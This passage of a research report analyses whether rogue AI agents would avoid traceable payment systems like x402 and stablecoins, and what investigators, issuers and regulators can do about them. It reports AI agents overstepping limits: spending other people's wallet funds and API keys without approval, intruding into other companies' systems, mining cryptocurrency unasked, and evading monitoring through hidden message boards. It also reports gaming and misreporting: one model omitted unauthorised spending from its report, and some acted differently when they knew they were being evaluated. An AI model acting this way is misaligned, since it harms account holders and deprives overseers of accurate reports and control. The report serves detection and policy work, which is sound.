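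There is little independent evidence for that claim. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises an interview on 19 February 2026 in which Wen said that thousands of agents were already running, competing for revenue on prediction markets and software platforms, and draining $1,000 in server credits within minutes. Tiphis's post *Surviving as an AI Agent* is written in the voice of an agent called Fortune Cat, which says it had spent more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud, the project's hosting service, and paid for its computing in USDC. A person may have written some or all of the post.

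The x402 data offers a rough check on Wen's number. A thousand agents each spending $10 a month over x402 would spend $10,000 a month in total, close to the top of Hodge's estimate of $5,000 to $11,000 a month for all likely agents. If thousands of automatons were paying for themselves, most of them must have spent very little, paid in USDC outside x402, or failed Hodge's tests. Many may also have been running on credit from the people who started them.

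Automatons depend on a company in any case. Wen has written about buying more servers for Conway Cloud, so Conway knows which machine each agent there runs on and could switch it off. If one of these agents lost its principal, Conway would be the best place to look for the agent. But other people can run the published code elsewhere, and Conway would have no hosting records for those copies.

These projects show that builders who want a self-funding agent choose stablecoins, which is consistent with the argument that x402 and similar systems are convenient for software. They are much weaker evidence of what a hidden agent would choose. Wen presents the project as a case for developing AI autonomy in the open, and an agent whose maker wants publicity has no reason to hide its wallet.

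### Agents that use someone else's account

A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, gives a small example of the second method. The user was running Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a folder containing an application's settings file, which held an API key for OpenAI's pay-per-use service. When the session reached its subscription limit, the agent wrote a program that continued the work on the pay-per-use service, which cost the user $453 in one day. The user had assumed that agents would ask before spending money, because another company's coding agent always had.

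OpenAI's billing system would have recorded valid requests with the customer's own key. Only the customer knew that nobody had approved the spending. The $453 charge gave them a reason to investigate, but they might not have noticed a charge of a few dollars.

Bonk (2026), in *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*, reported on 22 October that sources at several US banks had described agents acting in accounts independently of their users' instructions. If the reports are right, the banks had noticed agents that were probably using real customers' credentials. Card networks' records are most likely to point to a victim in such cases. However, the sources are unnamed, and their description would fit an agent that misunderstands its user as well as one that nobody controls.

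Using someone else's account without permission suits a rogue agent because the account holder has already passed the bank's or vendor's checks. But the account holder also has a strong interest in watching the account and may notice the agent's activity. When an agent pays from a wallet, there is no such person to notice unless the money belongs to someone else.

### Agents that pay another way

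An agent that avoids x402 still leaves some records. An ordinary stablecoin transfer is public, though no facilitator receives a URL. A bank payment is linked to an account holder's name. In both cases, the seller knows what it sold.

Observers would have difficulty deciding where to look, because a facilitator that receives no payments from a rogue agent has the same records whether the agent is paying somewhere else or doesn't exist. No rogue agent in the incidents reported in 2026 was shown to have switched payment methods to avoid being seen, but an agent that did so successfully would be the least likely to be reported.

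### Agents that take what they need

The clearest case of an agent spending without permission involved somebody else's wallet. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported that on 26 June OpenAI asked an internal research model to update a cryptocurrency trading app. Testing the app meant paying fees on Sepolia, a network where developers test programs using tokens with little real value. The model failed to get free tokens, so it looked for wallets that already held some. *OpenAI Internal Model Uses Someone Else’s Funds on Sepolia Without Permission* (AiSeek, 2026) adds that the model checked the balances of 362 addresses, found one with enough tokens, and used it to pay the fee.

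The model then left the spending out of its report on the work, according to *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026). AiSeek reports that OpenAI learned of it 91 days later, on 25 September, when the company extended its monitoring to records of past model activity.

Anyone could have looked up the transaction during those 91 days, but the public record showed only that a particular wallet had paid a fee. Outside OpenAI, only the wallet's owner could have recognised the payment as unauthorised, and they had hardly any reason to check because the tokens were worth so little. The case shows that an agent can use a fully visible system and still leave misleading evidence about who paid. It doesn't show that the model was avoiding a payment system, since it made an ordinary payment on a public network.

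OpenAI's agents also used other people's computing resources. During the July attack on Hugging Face, they got into other companies' systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). These included the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and the account of a user of another service. A search for purchases by the agents would not have found these intrusions. The customer might have seen a larger bill, and Modal Labs might have seen unusual activity, but the records would have been in the customer's name.

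Supercar Blondie's *Rogue AI agent went off script to secretly mine cryptocurrency without permission* describes another test, in which an AI agent tried to mine cryptocurrency without being asked to. Mining earns tokens by using a computer's processors, so the machine's owner supplies the resources. Internal security alarms exposed the attempt. A payment company would have seen any sign of it only if the agent had mined successfully and then spent the proceeds.

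### What criminals did when issuers froze more wallets

Criminals have faced a similar choice for years. Stablecoin transactions leave a public trail, and the issuer can freeze the coins. If criminals still use stablecoins with their money and freedom at stake, rogue agents might too.

Stablecoin issuers have been freezing many more wallets. Bitquery counted 715 freezes in 2023 and 4,166 in 2025 by Tether, which issues the dollar stablecoin USDT. From 2023 to 2025, Tether froze $3.29 billion at 7,268 addresses, according to AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025*.

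Criminal use of stablecoins grew anyway. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* from Chainalysis found that criminals clearly favoured Bitcoin through 2021, but that stablecoins had since grown to 63% of illicit transaction volume. Gizmodo reported that Chainalysis put the share at 84% for 2025. That figure needs care because one token had a large effect on it. PYMNTS's *Crypto Crime Hits Record Levels as Nation-States Dodge Sanctions* gives a share of roughly 60%, which rose further in 2025 because of A7A5, a Russian-linked stablecoin that tracks the ruble.

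The blockchain analytics company TRM Labs publishes enough detail for readers to subtract A7A5 from its totals. It estimates in its *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) that illicit wallets received $158 billion in 2025. TRM Labs' *Stablecoins at Scale* attributes $141 billion of that to stablecoins, including $72 billion to A7A5.

| | All illicit receipts | In stablecoins | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
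| With A7A5 | $158 billion | $141 billion | 89% |
| Without A7A5 | $86 billion | $69 billion | 80% |

TRM gives shares of 86% and 42%. The second is much lower, probably because TRM subtracted A7A5 from the stablecoins but not from the total. With A7A5 removed from both, stablecoins still account for about four fifths of the money.

Freezing may be too rare to change many criminals' minds. If all the money Tether froze in three years had come out of that one year's $69 billion, the loss would have been about 5%. In the formula, $pL$ was small compared with the convenience of a currency that almost every trading partner accepts. For example, A7A5 was created for the A7 network as part of a strategy to rely less on dollar-backed systems, but TRM found that USDT remained the dominant currency for the network's cross-border payments. ICIJ also reported that the wallets of Huione, a Cambodian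 conglomerate, kept sending very large sums in USDT while US authorities were cutting it off from the financial system.

Sanctioned groups kept using traceable currency but moved away from the companies most likely to check their identity. Between 2024 and 2025, money moving between these groups and centralised exchanges fell by nearly 30%, while money moving through decentralised services and high-risk services without KYC checks rose by more than 200%. TRM's possible explanations include better screening by the exchanges and the groups' greater fear of being detected or having their funds frozen.

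If rogue agents behaved the same way, they would keep using public blockchains. Investigators would still find their transfers but would have more trouble finding a company that knew who had made them. x402, when used without an account, resembles the services that gained business much more than the exchanges that lost it.

Agents may have even less reason than criminals to leave stablecoins. A criminal usually wants ordinary money and has to find someone who will exchange stablecoins for it, while an agent can spend stablecoins directly on servers and model access. AMLBot also found that Circle, which issues the USDC the agent would be using, freezes funds only in response to court orders and sanctions.

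The choice of currency also varies by crime. TRM found that sellers of illicit goods used stablecoins almost exclusively, while ransomware groups and hackers often took bitcoin and turned to stablecoins later, when laundering the proceeds. Practical needs seem to matter at least as much as the risk of being traced. An agent's needs depend mainly on which payment methods hosts and model vendors accept.

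However, the crime figures count only wallets that investigators have already connected to crime. In *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity*, Marrinan (2026) explains that forensics firms report only what they can establish with more than 99% accuracy, so they miss many real cases. TRM calls its total a floor and expects to revise it upwards. That total covers five blockchains, but not Base or Solana, the two main networks for x402. The figures omit criminals who successfully avoided traceable money, so they show that many criminals used stablecoins but not what share avoided them.

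Better detection can also raise measured growth rates. *Russia and Iran are increasingly turning to crypto* (Garcia, 2026) cites Chainalysis's finding that cryptocurrency received by sanctioned entities rose 694%. TRM found growth of over 400% and attributes part of it to newly sanctioned groups and to better identification of wallets belonging to groups already under sanctions. A similar rise in sightings of rogue agents could mean that there were more of them or that investigators had become better at finding them.

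### What models could do in tests

To avoid these systems, a rogue agent also needs alternatives, and evaluations give some idea of which ones a model could use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks models' results on 11 of the 20 tasks in RepliBench, the Institute's tests of self-replication. The best model's success rate was below 5% in early 2023, and by the summer of 2025 two models had success rates above 60%.

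The models did best at simplified versions of getting money and computing power. They did worse at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them. A rogue agent with those abilities might buy a server and then fail to keep running on it, leaving a brief series of payments and an abandoned account. The agent would be fairly easy to find if someone connected the payments to the server.

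The Institute's later success rate combines many tasks, so it doesn't show whether models had improved at the identity checks that all of them failed earlier in 2025. This matters because a model that can't open a bank account has to use something like x402, borrow an account or steal. As models get better at passing identity checks, they gain other ways to pay, so a model's absence from x402 is more likely to be a choice.

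Agents are also getting more tools to pay with. The Institute classified more than 1,000 publicly listed interfaces that connect AI systems to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new ones let a system carry out transactions rather than only read data. Any of these would give an agent an alternative to x402.

All of these results are more than a year old, and models have improved quickly since. They also measure what a model can do when a researcher tells it to. The Institute found no evidence that models had tried to replicate themselves unprompted. RepliBench does not test whether a model would choose a less visible way to pay, and an agent that is very good at opening accounts might not try to hide them.

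### Why the agents people catch are a poor sample

Investigators learn about agents that leave evidence where somebody looks, a point The Next Web made about the message boards. OpenAI had accepted a 20% increase in computing costs for new safety monitoring, which missed a two-month campaign on a public website. Anthropic found breakouts of its own by auditing 141,006 evaluation runs after OpenAI's first incident became public. The Next Web concluded that people at the two companies and outside researchers had found the breakouts, and automated detection had found none.

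That conclusion is slightly too strong. Axios reported that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on duty decided that the test didn't need to stop. The tool had detected the problem, but staff misjudged what the alert meant.

Once people knew what to look for, they found more websites that the agents had used to communicate. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* reported that six groups of investigators had identified over ten previously undisclosed sites. Before those searches, a count of known sites would have understated how many the agents had used.

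The record of incidents also depends on what companies disclose. An AI agent found 24 of the incidents in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* by searching public documents. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's recent system cards, which are reports a company publishes about its models, and three came from one OpenAI blog post. Companies had shared only two more, anonymously. The difference between Anthropic and OpenAI may reflect only how much each company publishes, so it does not show that Anthropic's agents cause more incidents.

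This can strongly distort a count. Suppose, for example, that there are 50 rogue agents. Five are careless, and each has a 20% chance of being noticed within a year. The other 45 are careful, and each has a 0.1% chance. On average, investigators would notice one careless agent a year and 0.045 careful ones. The careless agents would make up 10% of the population but 96% of the sightings. Anyone studying the sightings would conclude that rogue agents don't hide.

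In that example there is also a 31% chance that investigators would notice no agent at all. The weight of an empty record can be calculated from the chance of getting one. If $\pi$ is the probability someone gives to the existence of such a population before looking, and $q$ is the chance of an empty record if it does exist, the probability after finding nothing is

$$\frac{\pi q}{\pi q + 1 - \pi}$$

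Someone who started at 50% and believed the population had those five careless members should drop to 24% after an empty year. If they thought all 50 agents were careful, $q$ would be 95%, and they should drop only to 49%. An empty record is therefore reasonable evidence against careless rogue agents but almost no evidence against careful ones. It would be no evidence against either if nobody had examined the records that year.

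### What would show that agents are avoiding these systems

The most useful evidence would come from rogue agents discovered by means other than payment or identity records, for instance when a cloud host found an unexplained machine or an AI company traced a stolen model. Investigators could then check how each agent had paid and whether it had ever registered or signed a request. This sample would not automatically leave out agents that had avoided these systems.

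Even a few cases would be informative. If investigators found ten such agents and none had used x402, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 26% of agents discovered this way used it. These agents would still be somewhat unusual, because the sample would exclude agents that nobody had found.

Finding no rogue agents among x402's customers would not prove that they avoid it, because many legitimate agents don't use x402 either. If only 5% of legitimate agents doing similar work paid over x402, and rogue agents used it at the same rate, there would be a 60% chance that none of ten rogue agents used it. Investigators would need to compare rogue agents with legitimate agents that buy similar things. Signs of avoidance would be a much lower rate of x402 use among the rogue agents, or an agent that stopped using x402 after learning that somebody was watching.

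Rule changes could also provide evidence. If a large facilitator or host began asking agents to identify their principals, researchers could see whether unidentified wallets disappeared and whether wallets with the same funders or suppliers appeared at services that didn't ask. Sanctioned groups' move away from centralised exchanges was visible in this way. A move by unidentified wallets would be harder to interpret, because honest customers who value their privacy would move too.

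Researchers could test for avoidance before any agent escapes by giving supervised agents a budget, a task that requires buying computing power and several ways to pay. They would tell only some of the agents that an investigator reviews one set of payment records. If those agents used methods outside these records more often than the others did, the model behind them would be capable of avoidance and inclined towards it. If both groups used the cheapest method, that would support the view that convenience matters more. Researchers should also compare each agent's account of its spending with its wallet, since the model in the Sepolia case left its spending out of its account.

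Agents may behave differently if they know they are being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute reviewed more than 2,700 transcripts of its evaluations, it found a few in which a model noticed it was being evaluated and acted differently. An agent that paid openly in a simulated market might have done so because it knew it was being tested.

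## What an operator can do after a sighting, and what wider coverage would cost

An investigator who has found a probable rogue agent can ask several companies to act against it. Most could do so quickly, but hardly any treat a missing principal as a reason to act.

| Operator | What it can do | Speed | Usual trigger today | Does a missing principal count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | Decline a payment | Before settlement | A sanctioned or high-risk address | No |
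| Stablecoin issuer | Freeze an address | Minutes once it decides, but a court order takes longer | Legal orders and sanctions | No |
| Card network or bank | Cancel a token or an agent's approval | By the next payment | Suspected fraud or a cardholder's complaint | Indirectly, because every agent needs an approved company |
| Key directory | Remove a key | Up to a day in Web Bot Auth's example | A decision by whoever runs the directory | Only if the directory's operator makes it a rule |
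| Website | Block a request | At once | Whatever the owner chooses | Only if the owner chooses |

### Declining a payment

According to Coinbase (2026), its facilitator automatically checks the addresses in every payment against those linked to sanctions or crime, a process called "know your transaction" (KYT). A wallet that an agent had just created would probably pass. The screening might flag the wallet if its first deposit came from a known theft, but not if the deposit was a customer's payment for honest work.

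KYT would be more useful after somebody had identified the agent. Szeftel (2026), in *Agentic payments compliance*, recommends a new screening for every payment because the US sanctions list changes every week. Szeftel works for Range, a company that sells this screening, but the advice makes sense. If an authority listed a rogue agent's address, every facilitator with an up-to-date list could refuse the agent's next payment. The authority would need a legal reason to list the address.

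The agent could then look for a seller that uses a different facilitator. Coinbase lists screening among the jobs that sellers take on if they settle payments themselves, and some of those sellers may not screen.

### Freezing an address

A theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 showed how fast issuers can freeze funds. According to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), Tether froze 971.1 million USDT 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later. Reuters' *Tether, Circle freeze $2.38 billion after Binance reports security incident* (2026) reported that the two companies froze over $2.38 billion that day. The thieves kept about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, which have no issuer to freeze them.

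Circle's written policy allows a freeze for only two reasons. One is a threat to the security or reliability of its stablecoin network, such as the theft of a key that creates new USDC. The other is a law, regulation or legal order that binds Circle. *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk*, a 2026 white paper, gives a longer list of reasons for issuers in general, including links to fraud, theft or terrorism. Neither list includes the lack of a known wallet owner.

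Circle can freeze an address but not individual tokens. If an agent moves its USDC to a new address before the freeze, Circle has to find and freeze the new one. Circle also reserves the right to object to an order against an address that holds many customers' money. An agent that pays through such an address would be hard to stop without affecting the other customers.

A freeze also alerts the agent. If the agent has made copies with their own wallets, those copies could move their money within seconds, so an investigator might do better to trace the whole group and find its servers before asking Circle to act.

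### Cancelling tokens and keys, and blocking visits

A card network checks a token at each payment, so a cancelled token should fail the next time the agent uses it. The network could also withdraw its approval of the company behind the agent, but this would stop every other agent the company runs. Similarly, if many copies of an agent share a key, removing that key from a directory would affect all of them.

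A website can block an agent for any reason, as Amazon did with Meta's Muse, but websites have a growing commercial incentive to charge agents instead. The Block's *Coinbase, AWS enable publishers on CloudFront and WAF to charge AI agents* (2026) reported in June that websites using Amazon's delivery network could start taking x402 payments by changing a setting. Amazon estimates that the infrastructure involved powers about a quarter of the internet. Websites that take these payments will have a reason to admit any agent that can pay.

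None of these measures switches the agent off, because only the company that hosts it or the vendor that supplies its model can do that. An agent that pays for servers by the hour would stop fairly soon after losing its money, but one running on stolen computing power could continue.

### Why rules for human payments miss agents

Banks and payment companies often look for unusually large or frequent payments. Suppose an agent buys search results, a web page, a data feed and some browsing time for each task, at one cent each. It would never trigger a rule that flags single payments of $3,000, but it would trigger a rule that flags 100 payments in a day on its 25th task that day, when it had spent $1.

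The same gap affects larger purchases. At October's price for completed rentals, an eight-GPU server cost about $15,800 for 30 days. A single monthly payment would exceed a $3,000 threshold, but daily payments of about $526 would not. A company could add up an agent's payments over a month, but it would then also flag ordinary businesses that rent servers.

Hodge points out that many controls also depend on a person being involved. A bank can hold a suspicious transfer while it phones the customer, but an x402 payment has no stage at which anyone reviews the purchase. In the specification's example, the authorisation expires after about a minute, so even a short hold would cancel the sale.

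### What US law requires issuers to look for

The *GENIUS Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) is the main US law on stablecoins used for payments. It treats licensed issuers as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. Issuers must identify their account holders, keep records, report suspicious transactions and comply with sanctions. They must also be able to block transactions that break federal or state law and carry out any "lawful order" to freeze or seize coins they have issued.

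The Act takes effect on 18 January 2027. Until then, US rules generally treat stablecoin issuers as money transmitters, which already have to run anti-money-laundering programmes and report suspicious activity. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) describes a rule that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US banking regulator, completed in October. The rule covers reserves, redemption and risk management, and leaves money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule.

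The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and its sanctions office, OFAC, proposed detailed duties for stablecoin issuers in April 2026. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering and Sanctions Compliance Program Requirements* (2026) distinguishes the primary market, where people deal directly with the issuer, from the secondary market, where the issuer is involved only through its program on the blockchain. One of its secondary-market examples is a person paying a vendor from a wallet they control. An ordinary x402 payment closely resembles this example, but it is less clear which market the payment belongs to when Circle also acts as the facilitator.

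| Proposed duty | Primary market | Secondary market |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Yes | No |
| Monitor for suspicious activity and report it | Yes | No |
| Be able to block illegal transactions | Yes | Yes |
| Carry out lawful orders | Yes | Yes |
| Comply with sanctions | Yes | Yes |

The reporting duty would start at $5,000, according to The Paypers. FinCEN decided against extending it to the secondary market because the burden might outweigh the benefit, even though it believes most illicit stablecoin activity happens there. A separate proposal covers customer identification. *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (Sanneh, 2026) reported in June that the agencies had limited it to issuers' direct customers and provisionally rejected a "global" requirement as unfeasible.

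Under these proposals, Circle would have to be able to freeze a rogue agent's wallet but would have no duty to look for it. The duty to block applies only when a law is broken, and the GENIUS Act does not make it illegal for software without an owner to spend stablecoins. A lawful order must also specify the coins or accounts "with reasonable particularity", so an order against every wallet without a principal would probably be too vague.

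Prosecutors could still act without finding a principal. US civil forfeiture law lets the government bring a case against property instead of its owner. FinCEN cites a June 2025 case against more than $225.3 million in stablecoins that the government linked to investment fraud. A similar case against a rogue agent's wallet would need evidence connecting the money to a crime. That evidence might exist if the agent had stolen the money, but not if it had earned it.

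### Whether the law covers facilitators

FinCEN currently defines money transmission as accepting funds, or something that substitutes for them, from one person and sending them to another person or place. A facilitator that only submits the buyer's signed authorisation never holds the money, so it appears to fall outside this definition, though FinCEN or a court could decide otherwise.

The GENIUS Act's separate definition of a "digital asset service provider" covers businesses that transfer digital assets to third parties but excludes those that validate transactions or operate a blockchain. A facilitator might qualify, but that would not require it to monitor its customers, because the Act gives that duty to issuers. *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in August the Treasury proposed extending liability under the Act to exchanges. But an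 agent that pays sellers from its own wallet may never use an exchange.

Sanctions law applies more widely, to every US person and company, and OFAC can impose civil penalties even on a company that had no reason to know it was dealing with a sanctioned party. This helps explain why Coinbase screens addresses for sanctions. But sanctions target particular people, organisations and countries, so a facilitator's screening would not detect an agent connected to none of them.

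A payment router that takes an agent's money and then pays sellers looks much more like a money transmitter. If the law treats it as one, it must already monitor for suspicious activity. The operator with the strongest duty to watch for it could then be one that outsiders rarely notice.

### The dispute over discretionary freezes

Circle and some law enforcement officials disagree about how readily an issuer should freeze money. Their argument concerns theft and fraud, but it would apply even more strongly to a rogue agent that had committed no obvious crime.

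Circle's *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026) argues that a company should freeze money only when the law compels it, because "the power to freeze is also the power to chill". Circle published this after thieves took more than $270 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency trading service, on 1 April. The thieves converted stolen funds into Circle's USDC, and many Drift customers blamed Circle for not freezing it. Jeremy Allaire, Circle's chief executive, said freezing funds at a private company's discretion would create a "moral quandary" (Fortune, 2026).

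Thomas Binger, a Wisconsin prosecutor, told ICIJ that investigators' tools "are not keeping up with the tools the criminals are using". Stablecoins can move in seconds, but getting a court order takes much longer. Scott Simons, a Wisconsin detective, knew of more than a dozen cases in which Circle had declined a request to freeze victims' money or a court order had come too late. Tether grants some police requests without a court order and says it has helped freeze about $4.7 billion.

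Legal orders do not prevent every mistaken freeze. The Block's *Circle unfreezes one of 16 blacklisted USDC wallets following backlash* describes how Circle froze wallets belonging to various unrelated businesses. ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator, connected the freeze to a civil case in New York and said nobody had given a basis for including all those businesses. The case was sealed, so outsiders could not examine the reasons for the freeze. Circle later restored one wallet, which held 130,966 USDC.

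Circle agrees that the law is too slow. It wants legal protection for companies that act quickly against illicit activity, with safeguards for property and privacy. The disagreement is mainly about who should decide until such a law exists.

The security argument for acting early is that waiting for a victim to come forward could give a rogue agent time to make copies that no single freeze would stop. But the evidence against any one wallet will usually be poor, so acting on it also raises a privacy problem. In the earlier example with 50 rogue wallets, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate also flagged 4,915 innocent ones. The harm from freezing every flagged wallet would be certain and would far outweigh the good, so a flag should lead to an enquiry before anyone freezes the money.

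### Three ways to see more

Operators could see more if every agent wallet needed a verified principal, if sellers of computing power checked their customers' identities, or if facilitators shared their warnings.

| | Verified principals | Checks by computing sellers | Shared warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity covered | All USDC payments, if Circle enforced the rule | Purchased servers and model access, however the agent pays | Most x402 payments |
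| Telling agents from scripts | No help | Some help, because vendors see a model's inputs and hosts see network traffic | A little help, from URLs and failed payments |
| Finding the principal | A name, unless the agent borrowed one | A name, unless the agent borrowed one | No name |
| Getting someone to look | Only if somebody investigates unverified wallets | The seller looks when a customer applies | Facilitators would have to agree who investigates |

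#### Verified principals

A blockchain does not show which wallets belong to agents, so a rule for agent wallets would have to cover every wallet or rely on people to declare their agents. Covering every wallet resembles the "global" checks that US agencies provisionally rejected, and a rogue agent could ignore a declaration rule.

Wider coverage would put people's privacy at serious risk because payments on Base are public and permanent. If somebody leaked the link between a name and an address, anyone could see that person's past and future payments from it. The trusted intermediary that Chan and colleagues proposed would reduce the risk, but it would be a tempting target for thieves.

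Many honest users would also find the checks disproportionate, since most paying wallets on Base are active on only one day and few people would submit identity documents to buy a one-cent weather forecast. People without documents, or with good reasons to hide their names, could not buy at all. The companies doing the checks would gain the power to exclude people from the market. A rogue agent could still pay in ether, which nobody can freeze, or use a name it had bought from someone.

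#### Checks by sellers of computing power

A self-hosted agent needs computing power whatever currency it uses, so checks by hosts would still work if the agent stopped using x402. They could also affect far fewer people, because a host could ask for identification only from customers who rented at least eight GPUs, roughly the minimum for a frontier-level model. Someone who wanted a small website could stay anonymous.

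Such a limit would miss agents that run smaller models, and it would have to fall as small models became more capable. Model vendors would need a lower limit, since buying model access can cost an agent much less than renting a server. Lowering the limits would require a larger number of honest customers to identify themselves, including researchers and activists who want to keep their work private.

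Large cloud companies could afford identity checks more easily than small ones, so a strict rule could give them a competitive advantage. Some agents would move to hosts that didn't check identities or would steal computing power. But they would have fewer hosts to choose from, and a host with a large unidentified customer would know which machine to examine.

#### Shared warnings

The four facilitators that handle most known x402 payments could notice a pattern spread across all their sellers if they compared records, but they don't have the principal's name.

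Sharing everything would create a record of what each wallet had bought across most of the market, including any personal details in the URLs. A false warning could spread from one company to all four and shut an innocent customer out of much of the market. Small facilitators might have to follow the large companies' warnings without any say in them. A rogue agent could still look for sellers that settle their own payments.

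Banks can already legally share suspicions through the Treasury's voluntary information-sharing programme, known as 314(b), and FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) would let stablecoin issuers join it. Facilitators that are not financial institutions would probably need a separate arrangement.

Companies could reduce the privacy cost by sharing only a wallet's address, which is already public, and a short reason for concern. Each company would keep its own URLs and disclose them only for a particular investigation. Before anyone froze the wallet, a host that received the warning could find out who had rented the machine.

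Of the three measures, checks on large purchases of computing power offer the most benefit relative to their drawbacks. They cover something a self-hosted agent must buy or steal, and they leave most small payments anonymous. Shared warnings could help hosts decide which existing customers to examine. A universal identity rule would identify more people, but investigators would have no reason to identify most of them.
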